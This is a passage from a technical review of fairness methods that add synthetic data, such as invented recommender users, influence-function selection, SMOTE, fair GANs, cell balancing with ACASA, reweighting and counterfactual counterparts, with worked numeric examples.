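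Full descent had reduced individual unfairness slightly more than the shortcuts on the training ratings, so overfitting is a likely explanation for its failure on the held-out ratings. It adjusts thousands of invented ratings to fit the exact errors in the training data, and some of those errors are due to chance. The shortcuts make only one choice between 0 and 5 for each film, so they are much less able to fit noise. Overfitting would be less of a problem for genres because each genre's error is averaged over many more ratings than a single user's, and full descent did beat the shortcuts for genres on held-out ratings.

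The invented users may also work partly as extra regularisation. An invented rating of 0 adds the term (0 − ũₐ·vⱼ)² to the loss, which penalises large numbers in the film's list much as λ does. To find out how much this matters, one would have to compare the antidote data with raising λ alone.

### FairRoad: one invented user at a time

Rastegarpanah and colleagues let every invented user rate every film, which no real user does. *FairRoad* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) limited each invented user to 200 items and whole-number ratings. Its method adds users one at a time. For each one, it calculates ideal ratings for all items by gradient descent, keeps the 200 largest and rounds them. It then retrains the recommender before adding the next user, so that each new set of ratings can reduce the unfairness that remains.

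They tested it on simulated course ratings by 800 students and on 175,105 ratings by 6,931 users of the review site Yelp. An online tool identified 574 of the Yelp users as men and 742 as women, so the Yelp fairness scores depend on about a fifth of the users. The main measure, value unfairness, takes the difference between the system's average rating errors for the two groups on each item, then averages the size of that difference over all items. If the system overrates a restaurant by 0.3 stars for men and underrates it by 0.1 for women, the difference for that restaurant is 0.4.

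With 2% added users, FairRoad reduced value unfairness on Yelp from 0.126 to 0.102, while the 2019 method reduced it to 0.117. In the simulation, FairRoad reduced it from 0.280 to 0.199 and the older method to 0.226. RMSE rose by at most 0.004 stars in either dataset. The comparison somewhat favours FairRoad, because Fang and colleagues limited the older method to 200 randomly chosen items per invented user, although its designers had let it use all items. Much of FairRoad's gain probably comes from choosing items well.

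Improving one measure sometimes made another worse. In the simulation, data designed to reduce overestimation unfairness (the difference in how much the system overrates items for each group) raised the gap between the groups' average predicted ratings from 0.041 to 0.057. Fang and colleagues therefore added a way to improve two measures together. When the two gradients partly oppose each other, the method removes from each the component that works against the other and adds the results. Optimising both measures without this step still raised the gap in average ratings, to 0.052. With it, the gap fell to 0.035, and overestimation unfairness fell from 0.144 to 0.108.

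Fang and colleagues also wanted their invented users to get past a recommender's filters for fake accounts. In a two-dimensional plot of the simulated data, the invented users were scattered evenly among the real ones. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a test against an actual filter.

### Searching without gradients

Calculating gradients requires a target measure that changes smoothly with the data, which clustering often lacks. The k-means algorithm assigns each record to the nearest of k centres, so moving an added point slightly may reassign no records, and moving it a little further may reassign several at once. Chhabra and colleagues used a fairness measure called balance, which changes abruptly when records are reassigned. It compares each group's share of each cluster with its share of the whole dataset and takes the worst ratio, where 1 is perfect. If a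 group makes up 40% of the data but only 20% of one cluster, the balance is at most 0.5.

The researchers used a search program, RACOS, that needs only the value of F for each candidate set. It proposes sets of points to add, runs the clustering on each, learns which kinds gave good results, and draws its next proposals mainly from those. Such programs work poorly with many variables, and ten points with 80 features each require 800. The researchers therefore let the program vary only 100 numbers, which a random rule converts into the full set of points. For one less common clustering method, they avoided this search by writing the conditions for a finished clustering as equations, much as in the recommender derivation.

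The general search produced fairer clusters than ordinary clustering in all twelve comparisons, which covered four datasets of census records, bank customers, credit card holders and photographs of faces. It added no more than 0.1% to the number of points, but the gains were often very small. With k-means, balance rose from 0.3054 to 0.3077 for the bank customers and from 0.8696 to 0.8715 for the card holders. The largest gains were on the census data, where the average error of the worst-off racial group fell from 5.37 to 4.21, and on the bank data with spectral clustering, where balance rose from 0.48 to 0.55. The small gains are partly due to the stopping rule, which ended the search as soon as the clusters were fairer than those from ordinary clustering.

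Chhabra and colleagues then set a harder target, the results of algorithms designed for fair clustering. In six of the twelve comparisons, adding 0.1% or less was still enough to meet this target, but some of the dedicated algorithms in these comparisons were weak. On the census data, two of them had worse balance than ordinary clustering. The other six comparisons required adding between 15% and 50%. For the face photographs, adding 40% lowered the worst group's average error to 1344.5461, against 1344.5468 for the dedicated algorithm, a difference of no practical importance. The improvement was larger for spectral clustering on the card holder data, where adding 38% brought balance to 0.999, compared with 0.841 for the dedicated algorithm.

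The researchers also reported that their clusters were about as compact and well separated as those of the fair algorithms. But they measured this on the clusters from the first comparison, which used at most 0.1% added points, so it does not show how much additions of 15% to 50% reduce compactness and separation.

### Influence functions

An influence function lets a developer score many candidates after training the model once. For a model with parameters θ, trained on N examples, the estimated change in F from adding example z is

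−(1/N) ∇F(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

The last factor, ∇ℓ(z, θ), is the direction in which moving the parameters increases the loss on z. Training on z moves them the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Where the existing data determine a parameter firmly, H is large and training on z changes that parameter little. The gradient ∇F converts the change in the parameters into a change in the target measure. The sign is reversed when an example is removed. The matrix Sⱼ in the recommender formula plays the same role as H.

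In the earlier example of predicting one number for 100 people, the mean is 1. At that prediction, the gradient of the squared-error loss for a point of value v is 2(1 − v), and H is 2. The formula therefore gives a change in the mean of (v − 1)/100, as before.

F can be any smooth measure. *What Data Benefits My Classifier?* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the loss on new data, the difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities, and the loss on adversarial examples. It used the scores to delete real records instead of adding artificial ones. Deleting up to 5% of the training data clearly improved fairness and robustness on four datasets, while random deletions did not.

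### When influence estimates mislead

The formula assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it has a single lowest point with no flat directions, and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression with some regularisation meets these conditions, but neural networks usually do not. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, explains that for a neural network the estimate approximates how the trained model responds when an example gets more weight, rather than what retraining without the example would produce. Chhabra and Li's team avoided the problem by applying the formula to a simple linear model that takes a neural network's internal features as its inputs.

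Researchers disagree about how well influence functions work in deep networks. According to *IMU* (2025), a paper on making models forget data, an extensive study by Basu and colleagues found that the estimates often failed to predict the effects of retraining and that their accuracy varied with a network's depth, width and regularisation. Later researchers have contested some of these findings.

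Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a controlled test of influence scores on small GPT-2-type language models. They removed every training sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern, or about a certain fact, and trained a second model without them. For test sentences that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences as the cause. On average, the removed sentences scored higher than the rest, but the ten highest-scoring sentences for a single test were less reliable. With the best method, up to 86% of them contained the right pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars", about 30% did for reflexives such as "himself", and at most 35% mentioned both halves of the relevant fact. A plain keyword search found the reflexives perfectly. Many of the other high-scoring grammar sentences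 were still related to the pattern, so the scores were imprecise but not random.

Researchers also disagree about whether to keep H. Inverting it for a large network takes a lot of computation, so some drop it and simply multiply the two gradients. Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network on 200 points, 20 of them deliberately mislabelled. The usual influence scores failed to separate the mislabelled points from the rest, but the scores without H succeeded. In Sindlinger and colleagues' language models, however, the version without H was consistently the worst of three. The tasks are very different, and there is no obvious reason why the same method should be best for both spotting wrong labels and tracing grammar.

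Influence estimates can be inaccurate even for logistic regression if the model has about as many parameters as training examples. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) found that the standard formula typically underestimates the effect of removing points in this case, because it ignores how each removal changes H. The paper's correction divides a point's influence by 1 − h, where h measures how much that point alone contributes to determining the parameters. The correction makes little difference when there are many examples per parameter or regularisation is strong. When points are added, the formula can instead overestimate their effect, as in the example of the mean.

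The greatest difficulty for antidote data is that developers add points in groups, and they usually estimate a group's effect by summing the individual scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that these sums correlated well with the true effects of removing groups in a range of real datasets, even where the sums were far from the true size of the effect. They also showed that this correlation is not guaranteed. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested groups of similar examples, whose effects are harder to estimate. The correlation was strong for simple digit recognition but near zero for the harder combinations of data and model.

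Summing individual scores can underestimate or overestimate the effect of a group of similar points. If two training examples are near copies, removing either does little because the other remains, but removing both may do a lot. A group's effect can therefore be much larger than the sum of its members' effects, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes as common. When near copies are added instead, the first has most of the effect and the second has less than its score predicts.

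Heo and colleagues correct for this by adding a term for each pair of examples, which is positive when both push the target measure the same way. In the example of the mean, let F be the squared distance between the prediction and 5, the value that equalises the two groups' errors. F starts at 16, and the standard formula predicts that each added point of value 10 will lower it by 0.72. Adding 80 points would then lower F by 57.6, which is impossible because a square cannot be negative. With the pair terms, the estimated change for k points is −0.72k + 0.0081k², and the best k is about 44. Adding 44 points reduces F to about 1.6, but reaching zero takes 80. The corrected formula underestimates the number needed because it still assumes that each point moves the mean by the same amount.

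Ignoring the overlap can make choosing examples by score worse than choosing them at random. When Heo and colleagues used summed scores to choose training examples for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the model averaged 57.3 on seven tests, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 66.9 when the scores included the pair terms. A sensible developer would therefore use influence scores to narrow down the candidates, add a few at a time, and retrain to check the results.

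### Testing the case for adding data

People who favour antidote data argue that adding points is easier than changing the algorithm and works for any measurable goal. They also argue that a few points are enough and that adding them reduces accuracy only slightly.

Adding data is clearly easier for outsiders, who cannot change the algorithm. For the owner of the system, the advantage is doubtful. Fang and colleagues assume that the provider knows all the ratings, parameters and algorithms, and such a provider could usually change the algorithm too. In the polarisation experiment, Rastegarpanah and colleagues chose a polarised starting point on purpose, and changing two settings would have been simpler and more effective than adding invented users. With lists of eight numbers instead of four and a λ of 10 instead of 0.1, the same algorithm had a polarisation of 0.2, lower than the 0.29 achieved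 with the invented users, and a slightly smaller error on validation ratings (0.87 against 0.90). Chhabra and colleagues concede that their clustering search is generally slower than dedicated fair algorithms and needs careful tuning. However, Fang and colleagues compared FairRoad with adding an unfairness penalty to the training loss, and found that the penalty reduced value unfairness on Yelp only to 0.123, while FairRoad reduced it to 0.102. A heavier penalty might have reduced it further, but this result suggests that changing the algorithm is not always the better option.

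Developers can search for points to add for any measurable goal, but gradients and influence functions need smooth measures. The equal opportunity gap is not smooth, because it counts how many people pass a cut-off. Developers can replace the counts with average predicted probabilities, which only approximates the gap, or use a slower search without gradients. Even when a goal is measurable, added data may not be able to reach it without harming other goals. In *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?*, Nahin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) calculate a separate influence score for each class and point out that one training example can help some classes and harm others. They also show that two examples with opposite side effects can benefit every class when combined, so developers should judge whole sets of points by several measures.

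The small budgets look larger when counted in ratings instead of users. The ten invented users in the polarisation experiment rated all 1,000 films, which added 10,000 ratings to about 110,000 real ones, or 9%. On Yelp, 2% more users with 200 ratings each added about 16% to the number of ratings. The smallest successful addition reduced group unfairness with five users, who supplied 5,000 ratings, under 2% of the training data. In clustering, the number of added points ranged from a handful to half the dataset. A small budget can therefore be enough, but this can't be assumed before trying it.

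The evidence on accuracy is the most favourable, at least for recommenders. Errors on held-out ratings fell for every genre in the group fairness experiment, and FairRoad left the RMSE almost unchanged. These figures measure how well a system predicts ratings that people chose to give, usually for films or restaurants they had picked themselves. To learn whether the new recommendations serve people better, the system's owner would have to show users both the old and new ones and compare what they choose and how they rate it.

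## Synthetic examples for groups with too little data

For tables of personal records, developers rarely calculate each artificial example from its effect on the target measure. They usually find the cells with the fewest records, generate more examples for those cells, and check the target measure after training. Suppose the bank's 10,000 training records contain 6,000 borrowers in group A who repaid and 2,000 who defaulted, and 1,000 of each kind in group B. Full balancing, the simplest plan, raises every cell to the size of the largest. This would require 14,000 artificial borrowers: 4,000 defaulters in group A, and 5,000 repayers and 5,000 defaulters in group B.

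### Interpolating between real records

The best-known way to generate such records is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues published in 2002. More than 34,000 works now cite it, according to a review by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*. Its inventors wanted to help classifiers with rare labels, but a developer can use it for group fairness by applying it within a single cell. The method takes a real record xᵢ, finds its nearest neighbours in the cell (five in the original version), picks one of them, xⱼ, at random, and places a new record somewhere on the line between the two:

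x_new = xᵢ + t(xⱼ − xᵢ), with t drawn at random between 0 and 1.

Suppose a group B borrower who repaid has an income of 0.40 and a debt of 0.30 on the bank's scale from 0 to 1, and a similar borrower who also repaid has 0.50 and 0.20. If t is 0.3, the invented borrower has an income of 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.43 and a debt of 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.27, and is also placed in group B and labelled as having repaid. The same calculation can produce fractions for yes-or-no features, such as whether someone has a driving licence, so developers round those to 0 or 1.

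SMOTE assumes that someone halfway between two repayers would also repay, which may be false where repayers and defaulters have similar features. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, tested this assumption for rare labels. They generated points from half of the real data and found each point's nearest neighbour in the other half. On a diabetes dataset, that neighbour had the wrong label 49% of the time for the median of 91 SMOTE-like methods. But real records with the rare label did about as badly in the same test, so the result mostly reflects overlap between the two classes.

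Developers also have to set the test data aside before they interpolate. Otherwise some of the invented training records will closely resemble test records, and the model will look better than it is. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE make this mistake.

### Generators that learn a whole dataset

Generative models learn the distribution of the records instead of connecting pairs of them. *FairGAN* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), an early generative model for fairness, has one generator and two discriminators. As in any generative adversarial network, one discriminator learns to distinguish generated records from real ones. The other receives only generated records, without the group column, and learns to predict the group. The generator is trained against both, so that its records look real but do not reveal who belongs to which group. If the groups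 really differ, it cannot fully achieve both aims, and the developer sets how much weight each gets.

FairGAN was tested on 48,842 census records, with the task of predicting whether a person earned over $50,000. A linear classifier trained on real records predicted the higher income for men more often than for women, by 17.8 percentage points. When the classifier was trained on FairGAN's records and tested on real people, the gap was 4.6 points, and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.2%. The gap varied widely between the five generated datasets, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Assigning gender at random almost eliminated the gap within the artificial data, but a classifier trained on that data still had a gap of 15.8 points on real people, because the other features continued to reveal gender.

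FairGAN aims to equalise the rates of favourable predictions across groups, and its output replaces the real dataset, so it is not antidote data in the sense used here. It also changes the characteristics of a group's members, whereas cell balancing tries to imitate them and changes only their number.

Later generators enforce fairness in different ways. *Fairness GAN* (2018) can target equal opportunity by applying its fairness penalty only to generated records with the favourable label. *FairGen* (2022) first removes the real records that contribute most to bias, then trains any existing network on the rest. *FairTabGen* (2025) changes group proportions, and raised the minority racial group's representation in a set of hospital records by about 31%. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) uses decision trees instead of neural networks.

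Removing traces of a group from data can also remove useful information. *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (2025) compared models trained on entirely synthetic data by their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On one dataset, the AUC was 0.84 with real data, 0.81 with CTGAN, a general-purpose generator, and 0.71 with DECAF, a generator designed for fairness. On a harder dataset, the AUC was 0.62 with both real data and CTGAN, but 0.51 with DECAF, which is hardly better than guessing.

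### Two sources of an equal opportunity gap

Ma and colleagues worked out when adding examples to cells should narrow an equal opportunity gap. They assumed the model does not use group membership, so it treats people with the same features alike. A gap can then arise in two ways.

The groups may have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with the favourable label. In the bank's data, 75% of group A and 50% of group B repaid. The model's estimate for an applicant depends on how many similar borrowers repaid, and repayers from group B are scarce. Suppose the bank added perfectly realistic group B repayers until 75% of that group repaid, which takes 2,000 of them. The odds of repayment (repayers divided by defaulters) that the model learns for an applicant with features x would then become

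new odds = old odds × (1 + (R − 1) q(x)).

R is the ratio of the two groups' odds of repayment, here 3/1 = 3, and q(x) is group B's share of the repayers with those features. If 40% of applicants like her repaid, the old odds are 0.67 and the bank refuses her. If half of those repayers are in group B, the odds double to 1.33, her estimated probability of repaying rises to 57%, and the bank approves her. If only a tenth are in group B, the odds rise to 0.8 and the probability to 44%, so the bank still refuses her. The boundary therefore moves furthest where group B makes up the largest share of repayers.

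Unequal group sizes can produce a gap even when the base rates are equal. Suppose a pattern of deposits is equally common in both groups, but 30% of the group A borrowers with this pattern repay, compared with 80% of those in group B. If group A makes up 80% of the data, the model learns a repayment probability of 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.40 and refuses everyone with the pattern. With groups of equal size, it would learn 0.55 and approve them. Equalizing the groups helps group B here only because its members with this pattern repay more often than those in group A. If they repaid less often, adding more of them would lower the learned probability and could widen the gap.

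Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each source creates a gap of at least a certain size. The most important condition is that group B is overrepresented among the deserving applicants whom the model narrowly rejects. For one source, this lower bound grows with the difference in base rates, and for the other, it grows in proportion to how far group A's share of the data exceeds one half.

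### When full balancing helps

Full balancing removes both imbalances and also makes the two labels equally common. The main theorem of Ma and colleagues compares the gap before and after:

gap before − gap after ≥ K × (benefit) − C × √ε.

Let s be group A's share of the data and r_A and r_B the groups' base rates. The benefit is the sum of three terms:

- for the base rates, at least log(1 + 4(1 − s)(r_A − r_B));
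- for the group sizes, a constant times (s′ − ½), where s′ is group A's share once the base rates are equal;
- for the labels, log((1 − r_A)/r_A).

K is larger when many deserving applicants lie just below the boundary and when group B is strongly overrepresented among them. C depends on how many people lie close to the boundary of the balanced model.

The penalty is proportional to the square root of ε, which combines the generator's errors across cells. The error for a cell is the largest difference between any event's probability under the generator and its real probability. If 30% of the real repayers in group B rent their homes and 40% of the generated ones do, the error for that cell is at least 0.10. ε is the sum of these errors, each multiplied by the share of the final dataset made up of that cell's generated examples. For example, a dataset might have 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives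 in group A, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group B. Balancing adds 1,000 positives to group A and 2,000 to group B, for a total of 12,000 records. If the generator errors in those cells are 0.04 and 0.10, ε is 0.04/12 + 0.10/6 = 0.02, and its square root is 0.14. Cutting both errors to a quarter would halve the penalty.

The square root arises because many decisions can change with only a small loss of accuracy. Ma and colleagues show that imperfect generation raises the error rate, averaged equally over the four cells, to at most 2ε above the best possible. But changing the decision about someone whose chance of repaying is close to 50% barely reduces accuracy. If a share m of people get a different decision, the accuracy lost can be as small as a constant multiple of m². So with a loss of 2ε, the share of people whose decisions change can be proportional to √ε, and those changes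 may all hurt the same group.

Nobody knows K and C for a real dataset, so the theorem identifies what matters but can't predict the size of the improvement. It is also uninformative about SMOTE. With continuous features, points on the lines between real records cover almost none of the space that real people occupy, so SMOTE's error by this strict definition can reach its maximum, however well SMOTE works in practice.

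The theorem also assumes that the favourable label is no more common than the unfavourable one in either group. The bank's data break this assumption, and full balancing would work badly. With a perfect generator, it would multiply group A's defaulters by three and both cells of group B by six. The learned odds of repayment would fall to a third of their original value for features found only in group A, but stay the same for features found only in group B, because repayers and defaulters there increase by the same factor. A narrower gap would then come largely from refusing more people in group A, which is levelling down. Adding only the 2,000 repayers to group B would triple the odds for features found only in that group and leave the odds for features found only in group A unchanged.

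### Why a gap can remain

Even perfect balancing with a perfect generator may leave a gap. Balancing equalises the number of people in each cell, but the people in one cell may still differ from those in another. Suppose the balanced model approves everyone whose savings exceed a certain amount, and 90% of group A's repayers but only 75% of group B's have that much. The gap is 0.15, although all four cells are the same size. More data would not remove this gap. Ma and colleagues prove that, as the real sample grows and the generator error shrinks, the trained model's gap approaches that of the ideal balanced model, which need not be zero.

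A finite sample also introduces chance error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of real records. Generating more synthetic records does not remove this error, because the generator learned from the same real ones. Ma and colleagues also prove that no training method can improve on this rate in general.

### Choosing how much to add to each cell

Making all cells the same size is not always best, so Ma and colleagues propose a search called Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA). It keeps all the real records, starts with no synthetic examples, and considers adding or removing them in one cell at a time, in steps of a fixed fraction of the largest cell's size. If that cell has 3,000 records and the fraction is 0.2, each step adds 600 synthetic examples or removes 600 added earlier.

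To judge a step, the program divides the real data into parts, for example three. It fits the generator on two of them, trains the model on those two plus the proposed additions, and measures the gap and the error rate on the real records in the third. It repeats this with each part held out and averages the results. The program rules out any step that raises the error rate by more than a set limit, compared with the model without any additions. This fixed comparison prevents many small losses of accuracy from accumulating. Among the remaining steps, the program takes the one with the smallest gap, if it reduces the current gap by at least a minimum amount. If no step qualifies, the program tries nearby combinations of changes to several cells, and stops if those fail too. Finally, it refits the generator on all the real data and trains the model on that data plus the chosen additions.

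Ma and colleagues prove that the chosen amounts are close to the best that the accuracy limit allows, if the gap varies smoothly with the amounts and the validation measurements are precise. The smallest cell limits that precision. A cell of 30 records leaves ten in each part, too few to detect most of the improvements the search is meant to find.

### Simulations and a test on criminal records

The main simulation used the cell sizes from the example above (2,000 and 3,000 in group A, 1,000 and 3,000 in group B), 15 features per record, and a logistic regression model. Ma and colleagues compared SMOTE with ADASYN, a variant that concentrates on harder examples, and with reweighting that gave each cell the influence it would have had with the synthetic examples added. ACASA was allowed to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy. The table shows averages over 200 runs.

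| Method | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 0.280 | 0.619 | 0.771 |
| Full balancing, reweighting | 0.236 | 0.735 | 0.792 |
| Full balancing, SMOTE | 0.214 | 0.756 | 0.813 |
| Full balancing, ADASYN | 0.206 | 0.758 | 0.816 |
| ACASA, reweighting | 0.167 | 0.731 | 0.806 |
| ACASA, SMOTE | 0.145 | 0.753 | 0.821 |
| ACASA, ADASYN | 0.153 | 0.752 | 0.821 |

Where to add examples mattered more than how to make them. Switching from full balancing to ACASA cut the gap by 0.069 with either reweighting or SMOTE, while switching from reweighting to SMOTE cut it by 0.022 with either allocation. Even the best method left about half of the original gap.

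The large gains in accuracy are partly due to the test set, which contained 5,000 people from each cell. A model trained on data in which a third of the labels are positive does badly on a test set in which half are positive, and balancing the training data corrects this. In a population with the original proportions, the gain would be smaller, and accuracy might fall.

Ma and colleagues also tested extreme scarcity by keeping 3,000 people in each group and cutting the positives in group B from 1,500 to 30. Without added examples, the gap first grew and then shrank, because the model eventually missed most positives in both groups. Full balancing kept the gap much smaller over most of the range, but the results became unstable when group B had almost no positives left. With only 30 real positives, the method has to generate 2,940 more, so any peculiarity of those 30 people appears about a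 hundred times. The same happened when they cut group B as a whole from 3,000 to 60 people.

For real data, the researchers used COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants made well known by an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. The model used age, earlier offences and the type of charge to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years, and the groups were men and women. Over 100 random splits of the data, full balancing narrowed the gap whether it was done with reweighting, SMOTE or a diffusion model. ACASA narrowed it further in every case, mostly with its first accepted step. SMOTE again did better than reweighting, and the diffusion model did about as well as SMOTE when the limit was on accuracy. When the researchers set separate cut-offs for men and women to meet a fairness limit, full balancing sometimes gave worse predictions than adding no data, while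 ACASA gave better ones.

These results are weaker evidence about fairness than they seem. The positive label in COMPAS is reoffending, so equal true positive rates mean that the model flags the same share of male and female reoffenders. But people who do not reoffend deserve the favourable outcome, so anyone using the method for such decisions would also need to know what share of them the model wrongly flags in each group.

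### Does reweighting do as well?

Critics object that a developer can balance the cells without adding synthetic records. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared elaborate methods for protecting the worst-served group with two simple ones, reweighting and subsampling. Subsampling discards records from the larger cells. The simple methods matched the best results, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. For the bank, subsampling would mean keeping 1,000 borrowers from each cell and discarding 6,000 of its 10,000 records, so it suits large datasets best.

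Ma and colleagues agree that reweighting would do as well as a perfect generator in an ideal population. But they argue that real generators can fill sparse regions with new combinations of features and, if trained on other data, bring in outside knowledge.

Hassanat and colleagues make a stronger version of the objection for datasets with a rare label. They show that adding artificial examples of the rare class changes the model's learned log-odds by a constant, which a class weight would also produce, plus an error that disappears only if the generator is perfect. A generator that has no information beyond the training data is therefore of little use. They compared the F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, of 91 SMOTE-like methods and three simple alternatives: leaving the data alone, weighting the classes, and moving the cut-off. Across 17 combinations of dataset and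 model, even the best of the 91 never beat the best simple alternative by a statistically significant margin, and neural generators also added nothing.

Intharah and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their own benchmark. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods for tabular data, class weights did as well as SMOTE on all four of their measures. Tuning the cut-off gave a better balance between the two classes than SMOTE did. They also describe a preregistered 2025 study in which the researchers' new generator did no better than class weights. Simpler models benefit more from SMOTE. In an independent comparison they cite, SMOTE raised the average AUC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881 across 104 datasets, though that comparison did not include class weights. In another study, SMOTE was less effective than random subsampling for most classifiers on data with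 very many features.

This evidence concerns rare labels, and only part of it applies to group fairness. Moving a single cut-off cannot replace cell balancing, because the added examples change the odds by different amounts for different applicants, depending on q(x). Separate cut-offs for each group could close the gap where the law allows them. Reweighting the cells is the most appropriate comparison for antidote data, because both methods require knowing an applicant's group only during training.

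In that comparison, SMOTE did slightly but consistently better in the simulation by Ma and colleagues. The new feature combinations probably helped by smoothing the data, which included many extreme values, especially among group B's positives. Reweighting multiplies the influence of each extreme record, while interpolation places most new points closer to the others. The simulation used logistic regression, a simple model, and stronger models might not show the same advantage. Outside knowledge cannot explain the result, because every generator in these experiments learned only from the training records. Hassanat and colleagues accept that a generator with real additional information could pass their test, so this part of the defence is plausible, but it still needs a direct comparison with reweighting.

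Either kind of balancing also makes a model's probabilities less reliable. If a third of the real people have the positive label but half of the training examples do, the model's estimates will be too high on average. A lender that sets interest rates by estimated risk would have to correct them. In tests by Hassanat and colleagues, a single constant was enough to correct models trained with class weights. On datasets where the classes overlapped, 86% of the models trained with artificial examples remained worse than the original even after the best correction of this kind.

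Reweighting also has risks. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a disease that affects 13.5% of a minority and 10% of everyone else. The minority makes up 20% of the population, so the overall rate is 10.7%. They used a common scheme that weights the records so that group and label are unrelated, which gives each sick person in the minority a weight of only 10.7/13.5 = 0.79. The difference between the groups' rates of missed cases shrank, but about three quarters of that improvement came from missing 82 more sick people per 10,000 members of the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would not have noticed the harm. Adding synthetic patients in the same proportions would have much the same effect, so a developer using either method needs to check each group's true positive rate as well as the gap between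 the groups.

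## Synthetic counterparts for treating similar people alike

Balancing the cells of a dataset changes how a model treats groups on average, but two similar applicants from different groups may still get very different predictions. To narrow these gaps, a developer can add a synthetic counterpart for each real record, describing a similar person with the same label but a different gender, race or other sensitive attribute.

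### Who counts as similar?

Individual fairness requires that the treatment of any two people x and y differ by no more than the distance d(x, y) between them. This is a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast a model's output may change with its input. A bank could satisfy it by giving every applicant the same chance of a loan, so Dwork and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest loss among those that meet the condition. They also prove that the condition guarantees similar approval rates for two groups only if the groups are close under d. If group B earns much less than group A and d takes income into account, treating similar people alike can leave a large gap in approval rates.

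Someone therefore has to choose d, and Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, argues that this requirement has kept individual fairness out of practical use. She proposes approximating d by asking a knowledgeable human arbiter a limited number of questions about a sample of people. Comparing features alone would not be enough. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) notes that a young, obese person and an old, fit one have very different features but may have a similar risk of stroke. It also warns that the human judgement needed to recognise this similarity can introduce its own bias.

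Some researchers avoid the choice by calling two people similar only if all their features except the sensitive ones are identical. Real datasets contain few such pairs, so these researchers flip the sensitive attribute in existing records and compare the model's predictions for the original and altered records. Li and colleagues point out that a model can pass this test perfectly if the developer deletes the sensitive column, because the two records are then identical. The model could still discriminate through other features, such as a postcode.

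### Why changing one attribute is not enough

Other features often vary with the sensitive one. Li and colleagues give the example of methods that search for the change in age that most alters a prediction. Such a search can produce a ten-year-old with a doctorate. If it treats categories as continuous numbers, it can also produce someone with half a bachelor's degree and half a doctorate. A model trained on these impossible people may become less accurate for real people.

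Dahal and Kacker (2026), in *TabChange*, try to predict when it is enough to change one attribute and leave the rest of the record as it is. They use mutual information to measure how strongly two features are related. It is zero if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. In Adult, a widely used set of US census records, marital status and relationship (with values such as "husband") score 0.73, sex and relationship score 0.27, and race and country of origin score 0.10. If no score for an attribute exceeds 0.1, the method changes that attribute alone. Otherwise, it trains an encoder to compress each record so that a second network can't recover the attribute. A decoder then rebuilds the record with the new value and adjusts related features.

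Dahal and Kacker call a changed record natural if it obeys patterns found in the real data. On Adult, all records with flipped race passed this test, as did 99.8% of those the encoder and decoder produced to change sex. The rule was less reliable on a set of 1,000 credit applicants. All scores for sex and age were below 0.1, yet only 45% of the records with flipped sex and 43% of those with flipped age passed. For an older generator, which also adjusted other features, the pass rates were 85% and 79%. Scores for pairs of features can miss patterns that involve three or more, although some patterns found in so few records may be due to chance.

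Even a natural counterpart may be the wrong one for judging discrimination. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) imagine Clara, a mother whose university denied her tenure because she had published only 12 papers. The university also denied tenure to Mike, who had published 12 papers, which suggests that it treated Clara fairly. But if motherhood left her less time to write, a better comparison may be Vincent, who published 18 papers and got tenure. The choice depends on which effects of gender a decision-maker should correct for, and Álvarez and Ruggieri don't claim that either comparison is always right.

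Constructing someone like Vincent requires a causal model, which specifies how the sensitive attribute affects the other features. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) uses this approach to check whether a person would have received the same prediction with a different sensitive attribute. The developer first infers the unobserved factors behind Clara's record, such as her talent, then changes her gender in the model and recalculates everything that depends on it. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher, V and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks for these calculations. The developer still has to know what causes what, and Dahal and Kacker note that automatic methods for finding this out make mistakes that experts have to correct.

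### The 2023 antidote generator

Li and colleagues train a generator to produce realistic counterparts that can differ slightly from the original person in their ordinary features, without using a causal model. On the Adult dataset, two people count as comparable if they differ in at most one categorical feature and by no more than 2.5% of the range in each numerical feature (less than two years for age). The sensitive attribute is marital status, so a divorced counterpart of someone listed as a "husband" must also differ in the relationship column, which uses up the one categorical difference allowed.

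The generator is half of a generative adversarial network. It takes a real record, the sensitive value that the counterpart should have, and random noise, and produces a complete new record. Its last layer pushes each categorical feature towards a single value, so that a record doesn't mix two education levels, for example. The discriminator receives two records and the difference between them, and learns to distinguish real comparable pairs from pairs that include a generated record. To fool the discriminator, the generator has to produce records that are both plausible and close to the original.

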